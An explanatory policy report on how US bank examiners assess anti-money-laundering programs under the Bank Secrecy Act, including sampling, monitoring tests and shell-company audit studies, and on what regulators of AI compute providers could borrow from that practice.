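# How bank examiners supervise anti-money-laundering programs, and what compute regulators could borrow

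## Background: what banks must do, who checks, and what is proposed for compute

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds appear to come from a lawful source. Textbooks divide it into three stages. In placement, the launderer gets the money into the financial system, for example by depositing drug cash in a restaurant's bank account. In layering, the launderer obscures the trail by moving the money between accounts, companies and countries. In integration, the money returns to its owner in a form that looks legitimate, such as a loan, a salary or the proceeds of a house sale. Banks seldom see the crime itself, but they do see the customer and the pattern of payments. Since 1970, US law has required them to keep records of both and to report some of what they notice.

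That law is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which mostly limits secrecy despite its name. Government examiners visit banks regularly to check that they comply. Policy researchers have since proposed similar duties for compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, particularly advanced AI chips. For those duties to be effective, someone would have to check compliance with them too, and bank supervision is the obvious place to look for a method.

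### What the Bank Secrecy Act requires

An institution's core duty is to run an anti-money-laundering (AML) program to detect and report laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the BSA, describes the history of these programs in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), its proposal to rewrite the program rules. In 1992 Congress allowed the Treasury to set minimum standards with four parts, which bankers call the four pillars: internal policies, procedures and controls; a designated compliance officer; continuing employee training; and an independent audit function to test the program. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made programs mandatory for financial institutions. A 2016 FinCEN rule added customer due diligence, which many call the fifth pillar. The program rules now cover eleven kinds of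 business, including casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals.

Customer due diligence means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what activity to expect from it. The banking agencies publish their common examination manual through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). According to the FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a bank first collects and verifies a new customer's name, address and identification number, using procedures it tailors to its size, location and customer base. The bank then builds a risk profile of the customer and monitors the account against it.

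Where the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, broadly the people who own at least a quarter of it or control it. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank may rely on what the company tells it about its owners, unless the bank knows of facts that would reasonably call the information into question, so a front company with a plausible nominee can pass the check. These rules may change soon. FinCEN proposed a revision on 17 November 2026, with a comment period of 60 days from publication (FDIC, 2026). According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the changes concern, among other things, how often banks must collect ownership information and how they treat immigration status.

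Banks send the government two main kinds of report, of which the currency transaction report is the mechanical one. A bank files it for any cash transaction over $10,000, adding together all the cash that it knows one person has paid in, or taken out, at all its branches during a business day, according to FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). Banks may exempt some customers who routinely handle cash, such as listed companies, but not car dealers, pawnbrokers or casinos. Breaking up cash payments to stay under the threshold is called structuring, and it is illegal even if the cash was legally obtained. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

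Banks must use judgment to decide when to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). A bank must file one with FinCEN when transactions total $5,000 or more and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity, were designed to evade the BSA, or make no sense for that customer and have no reasonable explanation. The $5,000 minimum does not apply to crimes by the bank's own insiders. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting the facts, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect.

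Two legal provisions make this reporting workable. The first is a safe harbor, which FFIEC explains prevents anyone from winning damages from a bank or its employees for reporting them, even when the amount was too small to require a report. The second prohibits a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a report or otherwise revealing that one exists. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) justifies this secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage institutions from filing and endanger the people who file. But the prohibition is narrower than many banks had assumed. A bank may discuss the underlying transactions with the customer and say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal the report.

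### Who does what

FinCEN writes the BSA rules, under authority delegated by the Treasury Secretary, and can impose penalties. Other agencies do most of the routine checking of banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share the examination of state-chartered banks with state regulators, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) examines federally insured credit unions. All of them use the FFIEC manual.

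The Justice Department handles criminal cases. Around 2005 it began to require approval from its Washington headquarters for BSA prosecutions. According to *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, an article from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the department was responding to complaints from banks, FinCEN and the banking agencies that prosecutors were "criminalizing" compliance with the reporting rules.

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would shift the balance between the agencies by giving FinCEN a larger role in supervision. The OCC, FDIC and NCUA issued matching proposals at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. All of these were still proposals in late October, when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reported on them.

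The banking agencies conduct examinations, which are recurring inspections that take place whether or not anybody suspects wrongdoing. The agencies have a legal right to see the bank's records. An investigation, by contrast, requires a suspicion. For example, New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Swedbank after the Panama Papers leak of 2016. In July 2026 the bank agreed to pay $50 million. According to Morrison Foerster, the penalty was for withholding information from the regulator, not for the underlying AML conduct.

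An institution, by contrast, arranges its own audits. In an AML program, the audit is the independent testing that the law requires. The bank's own staff or an outside firm hired by the bank does the testing, and examiners read the results. Under licensing, an authority decides in advance whether a firm may open as a bank or, in export control, whether a company may ship a particular item to a particular buyer.

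Licensing, investigation and auditing each leave gaps. A license is weak evidence of how its holder will behave three years later. Investigators arrive after somebody has noticed a problem, and an auditor may hesitate to displease the client. Examination is meant to cover firms that have a license and a clean audit and have drawn no complaints.

### One customer's file

In a hypothetical example of how the duties fit together, a catering company opens a bank account. The bank records the company's registration details, checks the identity of its sole owner and asks what the business does. The owner expects mostly card payments and perhaps $4,000 a month in cash, and the bank enters this in the customer's profile.

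In the fifth month the company makes eleven cash deposits in three weeks, on separate days and at four branches. Each is between $8,900 and $9,800, and they total about $100,000. Within days of each deposit, the company wires most of the money to a trading company abroad. No currency report is due, because the cash never exceeds $10,000 in a single day. But the deposits trigger an alert in the bank's software, which has a rule for repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. The FFIEC manual gives this kind of filter as an example.

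According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), deposits close to the limit do not by themselves require a SAR; the bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the currency report. So an analyst follows up on the alert by comparing the account with the customer's profile. The account takes in far more cash than the owner predicted, and the foreign company has no visible connection with catering. The analyst calls the owner to ask where the cash comes from, which the secrecy rules allow, and gets a vague answer.

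The case goes to the compliance officer, who decides to file a report. The 30-day filing deadline runs from when the review gave the bank reason to suspect something, not from the alert. The report must include a narrative explaining why the activity is suspicious, and the bank must keep a copy and the supporting documents for five years. The bank does not have to find out whether the money came from drugs, tax evasion or something else. Law enforcement investigates that and may ask the bank in writing to keep the account open in the meantime.

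Some months later an examiner selects a sample of accounts that includes the caterer's. Under FFIEC procedures, the examiner obtains the account-opening papers, the due diligence file and two to three months of statements, and reads them for anything unusual. The examiner then checks whether the bank's monitoring system flagged the same activity, whether the account officer can explain the transactions, and whether the decision on filing a suspicious activity report was reasonable and on time.

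Examiners should not criticize a bank for deciding not to file if it had a sound process and followed it, unless the failure to file was significant or there was evidence of bad faith. The manual still directs examiners to check how banks document these decisions, but FinCEN and the banking agencies stated in October 2025 that no rule requires banks to document them. The manual's chapter carries a notice that an update is coming.

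The examiner uses the caterer's file as evidence of how well the bank's program works, and never has to establish whether the caterer was laundering money.

### Why compute raises the same question

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls were designed for objects that cross borders, but a customer on another continent can use a chip over the internet while it stays in a data center. People who are barred from buying the chips may therefore be able to rent them, and customs officers have nothing to inspect. The chip's manufacturer may know only that it sold to a cloud company. Only the cloud provider deals with the customer directly, much as a bank does, so the government can learn who is renting mainly by requiring the provider to find out.

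Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI gave the fullest early version of this argument in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI, and Egan and Heim turned the idea into a scheme openly modeled on finance. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify who was using their advanced chips, and no export rule covered access through the cloud. The law has since changed, most recently with a Commerce Department rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026.

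Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would make American firms lose market share and push China toward its own suppliers. They saw an advantage in renting out chips through the cloud, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be taken back. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold, measured in the total number of computing operations a customer uses. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total without looking at the customer's data. Warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold would give providers time to complete the checks, and a customer who crossed it unchecked would lose access.

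Above the threshold, a provider's duties would closely resemble a bank's. The provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and verify the details against government registries. It would ask what the computing power is for and watch for use that didn't match the answer. It would also keep records and report customers who fit "high-risk" profiles to a new unit in the Commerce Department. These reports differ somewhat from SARs because the government would define the profiles in advance. Possible markers include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, unexplained funding, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models need.

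Egan and Heim also drew warnings from financial regulation. Regulators did not enforce the BSA's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A developer could also do the equivalent of structuring by splitting a large project among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, but they expected a compute scheme to cost far less because it would affect only a few very large customers.

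Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would support the scheme by making shell companies harder to use. But in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting to it, so the register will not show who owns an American front company.

Banks and compute providers also differ in what they can see, which weakens the comparison. A bank sees the amount, date and counterparty of every payment, while a compute provider sees how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, but often not what the customer is computing. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and that it can be difficult even to distinguish training a model from everyday use of it. A provider's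 due diligence would therefore rely more on the customer's identity and ownership, for which even banks often take the customer's word.

Egan and Heim also ask how a regulator would notice that a provider was carrying out the scheme badly, or not at all, when the provider understands the technology much better than the regulator does. They suggest outside experts, rewards for whistleblowers, spot checks on customers, and penalties large enough to deter violations. Most of these help once somebody has spotted a problem. Their summary of the financial model names FinCEN as regulator, investigator and intelligence unit, but omits the banking agencies' examiners, who review banks' files.

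## What an examiner does: the FFIEC manual

Bank examiners work from the FFIEC manual, which is available online, so banks read it too. The manual creates no legal duties, but Luttrell (2026), in *FFIEC BSA/AML Examination Manual updates*, describes it as compliance staff's most reliable guide to what regulators expect.

### How the manual is built

Examiners use four of the manual's chapters at every bank, covering how to plan the examination, the bank's assessment of its own risks, its AML program, and the examiner's conclusions. They choose among the other chapters according to what the bank does. Those chapters cover particular legal requirements, such as customer identification and currency reports, and particular products and customers, such as private banking and charities. Older editions divided the material into "core" sections, on the program and the law, and "expanded" sections,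 on the risks of particular activities. Some topics, such as accounts held for foreign banks, appeared in both.

Most topics have an overview, which explains the law and the agencies' expectations, followed by a list of examination procedures. Suspicious activity reporting alone has 25 procedures. The appendices include a description of structuring and, in Appendix H, a list of documents that examiners may ask a bank for. That list took up twenty of the more than 300 pages in the first edition (FFIEC 2005).

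### How often examiners come

US law requires a full on-site examination of insured banks every 12 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). Each examination cycle must include a review of the AML program.

Smaller banks can qualify for an 18-month cycle if they are well capitalized and well managed. Congress has raised the size limit for this exception three times since 2015. ABA Banking Journal (2016) reported that the first increase, from $500 million in assets to $1 billion, would add an estimated 611 institutions. The limit rose to $3 billion in 2018 and to $6 billion in September 2026. The agencies still monitor these banks from a distance between visits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

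At large banks, examiners may spread the work over the whole cycle in a series of targeted reviews. One might cover private banking, and another the software that monitors transactions.

### Planning: what to look at

Examiners decide most of what they will look at before they visit. Under FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning*, they start with the previous examination report, the bank's response to it, the bank's own risk assessment and its latest independent test. They aim to put more work into the riskier parts of the bank.

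In its risk assessment, the bank identifies which of its products, services, customers and locations are most likely to be used for laundering. The assessment guides the rest of the plan, so a bank that understated its risks could steer examiners away from them. The FFIEC manual partly protects against this by requiring examiners to write an assessment for the bank if its own is missing or inadequate. Examiners can also use the reports the bank has filed with FinCEN, which it can't edit afterward.

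From that database an examiner can find the bank's heaviest users of cash, the people it reports most often, and any sudden change in the number of reports. The FDIC advises its examiners to request no more than a year of filings, and three months or less for banks that file a lot. The agencies set no quotas for SARs, and examiners should not criticize a bank merely for filing fewer than its peers. But if a bank's filings have risen or fallen sharply, examiners should find out why. A compute regulator could plan examinations this way only if providers first had to send it regular reports.

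Examiners also read the bank's correspondence with law enforcement, which can include subpoenas, requests to keep a suspect's account open, and letters acknowledging that the bank supplied highly useful information. The acknowledgment letters are among the few signs of a program's results that examiners see at this stage.

The examiner then writes a plan, which must cover the bank's risk profile, the staff needed, the procedures to use and how far to rely on the bank's independent testing. A request letter to the bank follows. FFIEC's *Appendix H* offers a long list of possible items, including:

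- the AML program, with the minutes recording the board's approval
- résumés of people newly overseeing the program
- names of staff who should have attended training but did not
- accounts that the bank itself considers higher-risk
- the rules in its monitoring software, and an independent validation of them
- cases in which it considered a SAR but did not file one
- a log of criminal subpoenas.

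The FFIEC tells examiners to tailor the request letter to the exam plan instead of sending the whole list, and to read the bank's response before they arrive. In an old request list, the FDIC told banks to have additional documents ready on the first morning of the visit.

### Reviewing the program

Under FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, the examiner first confirms that the program is in writing, that the board approved it, and that the minutes record the approval. The examiner then reviews each of the four pillars.

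To assess internal controls, the examiner looks at whether the policies fit the bank's risks and whether the program would survive the departure of key staff. Where the bank's size allows, no one person should control a whole process. The examiner also considers whether the compliance officer is competent, has enough authority and resources, and is independent of the business lines whose customers the officer may have to report. To assess training, the examiner reads course materials and attendance records and checks that the board receives training too.

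Independent testing gets the closest attention, because examiners may use it to reduce their own work. The testers must not be involved in the functions they test, and they should report directly to the board or to a committee mostly or entirely of outside directors. Examiners read the testers' working papers as well as their conclusions, so they can rely on some parts of the work and reject others. In the OCC's *Community Bank BSA/AML Examination Procedures* (2025), for example, an examiner accepts an audit of currency reports but rejects the same auditor's work on suspicious activity because it covered too little.

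Most of the procedures begin with words such as "review", "assess" or "determine whether". One suspicious-activity procedure, on account-monitoring software, includes the instruction "Determine whether the system's filtering criteria are reasonable." The FFIEC procedures set no numerical standard for "reasonable", such as a maximum share of missed cases.

The examiner therefore has to combine several pieces of evidence. The examiner first compares the list of rules the bank supplied with the bank's business. FFIEC gives the example of a filter for structuring that flags only cash totals above $10,000 in a day, which may need refining because it would miss people who stay just under the limit. The examiner also checks whether somebody independent has validated the programming, who can change the settings, and whether the bank has enough staff to read the alerts. A bank should not cut the number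 of alerts just to suit the staff it has. Finally, the examiner picks some accounts, looks for unusual activity in them, and checks whether the software caught it.

Two competent examiners could follow all these steps and still disagree. The wording lets one manual cover both a village bank and a global bank, but it makes results hard to compare between banks.

### Testing transactions and reports

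Examiners must do some testing in every cycle. They do not have to test every legal requirement, and they generally choose different areas from one examination to the next. They may map the bank's whole process for handling suspicious activity, and should then follow an alert through it from start to finish.

The examiner also selects customer accounts and reads their files, as in the caterer's case. Examiners choose the sample by judgment, which FFIEC tells them to base on the bank's risks, weaknesses in its monitoring, the quality of its audits, earlier findings, and recent mergers or other big changes. They may draw accounts from monitoring reports, currency reports, subpoenas or decisions not to file a SAR, and they must record which accounts they chose and why. This is a sensible way to find problems quickly. But because examiners pick accounts where they expect trouble, they can't use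 the results to estimate an error rate for the whole bank, and a customer who has never attracted attention is less likely to be in the sample.

In one procedure, the examiner checks whether the bank failed to identify any reportable suspicious activity. This is the closest the manual comes to a test of what the program misses. In another, the examiner reviews a sample of SARs to see whether they are accurate and clearly explain what was suspicious. Examiners may not read individual national security letters, which are confidential demands for records from the FBI and other agencies, so they review only the bank's procedures for handling them.

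Tests of the other reporting requirements are more mechanical. The examiner can find any missing currency reports by checking the bank's own list of large cash transactions against the reports it filed. For customer identification, the examiner samples new accounts to confirm that the bank collected and verified the required details. For beneficial ownership, the examiner checks whether the information is on file, which doesn't establish that it is true.

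Examiners can test a program without opening customer files, because FFIEC also accepts analytical reviews, in which they work from summary reports. Since February 2026, OCC examiners have been able to choose analytical and other reviews instead of testing transactions at what the OCC calls community banks, which now include banks with up to $30 billion in assets. They can also carry forward satisfactory conclusions about the compliance officer and training from the previous examination, but not twice in a row. The OCC presents these procedures as a way to spare low-risk banks unnecessary work. Under them, a community bank could pass an examination without the examiner reading a single customer's statements. The law firm Davis Polk found it unclear how the procedures fit with the FFIEC manual, since the OCC describes them both as a supplement to it and as the baseline.

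### How findings reach the board and the rating

After the testing, the examiner drafts comments for the report of examination, the formal document that the agency sends to the bank. FFIEC's *Developing Conclusions and Finalizing the Exam* lists the points on which the examiner must reach a preliminary view, including whether the bank understands its risks, whether each pillar is adequate, and whether directors and senior managers commit to fixing problems. The broadest point is whether the program is "reasonably designed to assure and monitor compliance with the BSA", given the bank's risks.

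For each deficiency, the examiner records what it is, how long it lasted, how serious it is and what the bank must do about it. The examiner also notes whether the bank or its testers had already found the problem, since that would be some evidence that the bank's own checks work. The examiner discusses the findings with the colleague in charge of the examination and, if enforcement action may be needed, with the agency's managers and lawyers.

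Directors normally learn of the findings from the report itself. The agencies can also issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice of a deficiency. Until recently, examiners could also make recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) describes a September 2026 rule that abolishes recommendations at banks the OCC and FDIC supervise. Examiners may still offer "observations", but the bank need not respond to them, act on them or show them to its board. Directors may therefore never learn of a minor weakness in an AML program. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule.

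Findings also affect the bank's overall rating, known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The AML program has no component of its own, and examiners usually count its weaknesses against management. A bank with a poor management rating can lose its eligibility for the 18-month examination cycle. The banking agencies have proposed the first overhaul of CAMELS in 30 years, to focus it on material financial risk. AML failures would then probably count for less, since a bank can launder money for years without endangering its solvency.

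### An example: the bank with a money transmitter

A hypothetical national bank has $9 billion in assets. It is too big for the 18-month examination cycle, so the OCC examines it every year, but it is small enough for the community-bank procedures. Two years ago it opened an account for a money transmitter, a company that sends workers' earnings to their families abroad through 60 shops that act as its agents. Last year's examination focused on other business.

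This year the examiner adds the manual's procedures for nonbank financial institutions to the plan. In the request letter, the examiner asks for the bank's policies on these customers, a list of their accounts with average balances and monthly transaction volumes, the bank's assessment of their risks, a sample of account-opening documents, and a list of the SARs and subpoenas that concern them.

The bank has eleven such accounts and rates three as high-risk, including the transmitter's. Its auditor tested currency reports thoroughly but never looked at how the bank monitors these customers. The examiner therefore relies on the audit for currency reports and tests the monitoring by reviewing all three high-risk accounts.

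The examiner first checks the transmitter's file for the minimum that FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* expects of a bank with this kind of customer. The bank should have verified the company's identity, confirmed its FinCEN registration and any required state licenses, and assessed its risk. The file shows that the bank did all of this and that the company has renewed its FinCEN registration, as it must every two years.

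A bank may also visit a high-risk transmitter's premises, obtain a list of its agents, or read its AML program and the results of its independent tests. FFIEC doesn't expect every bank to do all of this, but this bank's own policy calls for a new list of agents every year, and the file contains only the original one.

The examiner then compares the account statements with what the transmitter predicted when it opened the account. The transmitter expected to wire about $2 million a month to two countries, but over the last three months it has averaged $5 million a month to four countries. The bank's software raised no alert because it compares each customer's activity only with that customer's recent activity, and the volume grew gradually. The FFIEC cautions banks against monitoring accounts based purely on their history.

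The account officer explains that the transmitter has signed up 25 more shops, which may well be true. The bank is not responsible for the transmitter's compliance with the BSA, which the Internal Revenue Service or the states examine. A cloud provider that rents chips to a reseller would be in a similar position, because its customer also has customers.

The examiner finds that the bank failed to follow its policy on agents, left the customer's profile out of date, and used monitoring that could not detect gradual growth. In the draft comment, the examiner adds that the problem lasted about a year, that neither the bank nor its auditor had noticed it, and that the bank should correct the monitoring for all eleven accounts. The agency then decides whether the weakness amounts to a violation.

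### How the manual has changed

FFIEC issued the first edition of its manual on 30 June 2005. Until then, each agency had used its own procedures. According to the OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2025), the manual was meant to have examiners apply consistent procedures to commercial banks, savings associations and credit unions. The first edition already included risk-based planning, in which examiners identified the bank's risks and set the scope of their work, if possible before they arrived at the bank.

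New editions appeared in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014. Since then, FFIEC has revised individual sections, which it lists in a change log last updated in February (FFIEC 2026). In May 2018 it revised the section on customer due diligence and added one on beneficial ownership, as FinCEN's 2016 rule took effect. In April 2020 it rewrote the four chapters that apply to every bank. In 2021 it revised sections on customer identification, currency reports, charities, independent cash-machine owners and politically exposed persons, among others. In August 2023 it reorganized the material on information sharing, private banking and foreign banks to match the regulations.

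The 2020 rewrite also separated what the law requires more clearly from what the agencies expect, as ABA Banking Journal (2020) reported. For example, the 30-day deadline for filing a SAR is law, while the advice to test monitoring thresholds periodically is an expectation. This matters to banks because an examiner can cite a bank for breaking a rule but not for departing from guidance. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Update BSA/AML Examination Manual* (2021) reported the same clarification in the next round of changes.

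The rewrite did not cover the chapter on suspicious activity reporting. The log lists only one change to that chapter since 2018, the removal of references to reputation risk, so most of its text is at least twelve years old. That helps explain its outdated instruction on documenting decisions not to file a report. The section on money transmitters and other nonbank financial institutions does not appear in the log.

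Reputation risk is the danger that a bank's customers or conduct will damage its public standing. In the manual's latest logged change, on 27 February 2026, FFIEC removed every reference to reputation risk from the suspicious activity chapter and four other sections. Orrick's *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council removes reputation risk from BSA/AML manual* (2026) traces the change to an August 2025 executive order that directed regulators to stop considering reputation risk in their oversight. The change imposed no new requirements on banks.

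### What outsiders cannot see

The manual is public, but almost everything examiners produce with it is secret. Examination reports, ratings and the letters between a bank and its examiners are "confidential supervisory information". They belong to the agency even when the bank holds a copy, and the bank generally may not disclose them. They are also exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The SARs that examiners read are covered by separate secrecy rules, which also bind the banks.

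The agencies keep examinations confidential for two main reasons. News of a bad rating could cause depositors to withdraw their money from a bank that might otherwise recover. Banks are also more likely to be frank with examiners if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers won't read what they say.

Because examination files are confidential, outsiders can read the instructions and the penalties but very little about the examinations themselves. They can't look up how many accounts examiners sampled at a particular bank, how often examiners found activity that the software had missed, or whether a bank deserved its clean report. The cases that become public, mostly through formal orders and penalties, are a poor sample because they are the worst ones. Inspectors general and Congress's Government Accountability Office can look at the confidential files, and much of what is known about ordinary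 examinations comes from their reports.

Some of the secrecy rules may change. The OCC and FDIC have proposed revising how banks handle and disclose supervisory information, which would generally make it more practical for banks to share, according to Morgan Lewis. The agencies also disagree about what to share with FinCEN. An April proposal from the FDIC and two other agencies (FDIC 2026) includes two options for changing how those agencies share information with FinCEN. The Federal Reserve's version leaves out the authorization to share confidential supervisory information, according to the accounting firm BDO.

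A compute regulator would not need as much confidentiality. Like banks, cloud providers would want to protect trade secrets and their customers' data, and they might be franker in private. But they have no depositors who could start a run, so a regulator could at least publish how many examinations it carried out, how large the samples were and what kinds of failure it found.

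## Reviewing a program versus testing its results

In a program-adequacy review, an examiner checks an AML program's design, staffing and documents to judge whether it would work if staff followed it, and checks whether employees do what the documents require. In outcome testing, the examiner checks whether the program catches launderers. An examiner of a single bank can't tell whether the program reduces crime, because a launderer whom one bank turns away may go to another.

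A bank's branches may ignore an excellent policy or follow a poor one exactly. Most of the FFIEC procedures concern whether the policy is good and whether the branches follow it, so a bank with a good examination report may still miss a lot of laundering.

### What each kind of check can find

The caterer's bank had a rule that flagged repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. A review of a program's adequacy may reveal that such a rule is missing or that nobody has time to read its alerts, but not that local launderers have started depositing $6,500 at a time.

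In transaction testing, the examiner reviews records from real customer accounts. An older edition of the FFIEC manual says the purpose is to determine whether the bank's policies and procedures are "adequate and effectively implemented". Testing can reveal late reports, skipped steps and sometimes a suspicious customer the bank overlooked. But the examiner doesn't know in advance which customers are launderers, and a launderer with good paperwork may look innocent. Even a random sample of accounts therefore wouldn't show what share of the laundering the bank misses.

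Model validation checks the monitoring software. Analysts commonly take a sample from just below the alert threshold and investigate it as if the software had flagged it. The caterer's bank might pull 200 customers who made repeated deposits of $5,000 to $7,000. If the analysts would have reported eight of them, the threshold is probably too high. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), examiners look for testing on both sides of the threshold, and regulators have taken enforcement action where staff shortages determined the results. This method finds missed cases only near an existing rule's threshold, so it may not catch a launderer who moves money with invoices for nonexistent goods and never comes near a cash threshold.

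In April 2026 the US banking agencies loosened their guidance on such models, replacing older guidance that included a 2021 statement on AML software. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) adds that the guidance is not enforceable and that examiners will not criticize a bank for not following it.

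In a seeded test, the tester submits known bad cases and counts how many get through. The tester might try to open accounts with forged documents, or deposit cash in a pattern that should trigger an alert. Because the tester knows how many bad cases went in, the result is a true miss rate, at least for cases of that kind. A seeded test can show that a rule doesn't work even though everybody follows it, but somebody still has to read the files to find out why a case got through. The FFIEC manual doesn't call for seeded tests, and political scientists have run the largest ones.

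### Emails to firms that sell shell companies

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and own property. That makes it useful to launderers, as long as nobody can trace it to them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global AML standards, requires countries to make sure the authorities can find out who really controls a company. In practice this depends largely on the firms that set companies up for clients, because usually nobody else records who the client is.

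In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms ask customers for identity documents. In about 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, posing as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company for limited liability, lower taxes and confidentiality. They found the firms through Google searches because no official list exists. Nearly half the firms were American, and most of those went into a separate US experiment. The emails asked what the company would cost and, in nearly all versions, which identity documents the firm would need.

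The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. The placebo was a harmless version from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorist-financing version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, the consultant cited the international rules, mentioned penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

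Two people coded every reply, counting a firm as compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, such as a passport. By that standard, 48% of replies were noncompliant, and 22% asked for no identification. One firm offered the terrorist-financing customer an anonymous company for an extra $25.

The table gives the results outside the separate US experiment, as percentages of all emails sent.

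| Customer | Emails | No ID needed | Uncertified ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,118 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 425 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Offered to pay extra | 381 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

Under FATF rules, firms should apply more scrutiny to riskier customers. The corrupt-looking customer got fewer replies than the harmless one, but was just as likely to be offered an anonymous company. The drop was almost entirely in requests for ID and outright refusals, so the warning signs seem to have put off careful firms but not careless ones. The terrorist-financing customer had more trouble, but about one email in 18 still produced an offer that required no ID.

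Non-replies make all of these figures harder to interpret. A firm that ignores a suspicious email may be screening out a criminal, or may just be badly organized. Findley and colleagues sent the firms that had never answered a follow-up asking only whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that too, so most of the non-replies had nothing to do with risk. But because firms received the different versions of the email at random, the 13-point gap in non-response between the harmless and terrorist-financing versions is good evidence that some firms did screen customers by not replying.

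Reminding firms of the international rules made little difference, so ignorance of them was probably not the problem. But in the US experiment, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service cut the share of emails that produced an anonymous offer from 11.1% to 7.6%.

A customer would have to approach an average of 7.8 firms in rich countries to get an anonymous offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. This ranking surprised the researchers. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, covered 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found that firms in rich countries were less compliant than firms in tax havens. Of the firms that replied in the US experiment, 41.5% asked for no ID, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. The United States did not regulate these firms, but several places that did had near-perfect records. That is some evidence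 that supervision works, although those places may also differ from the United States in other ways.

The researchers stopped at the offer and never bought a company, so some firms that seemed lax by email might have asked for a passport before filing the papers. *Enhancing corporate accountability through covert situational integrity testing (CSIT)* (Lord and Levi, 2024) describes an earlier, much smaller study by Sharman that went further. Sharman approached 54 firms under his own name. Of the 45 that replied, 17 offered an anonymous company, but he received only five offers that included a bank account.

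### A second round, and the banks

In 2020 and 2021 the researchers repeated the shell-company experiment with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. The share of emails that produced an anonymous offer rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that produced a request for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The list of firms had changed between rounds, so the small rise in anonymous offers doesn't prove much. Still, many countries had introduced new rules on company ownership in the intervening decade, and the researchers found no improvement.

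They speculate that governments had put their effort into public registers of owners. These registers often don't check what people enter, and the British one included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

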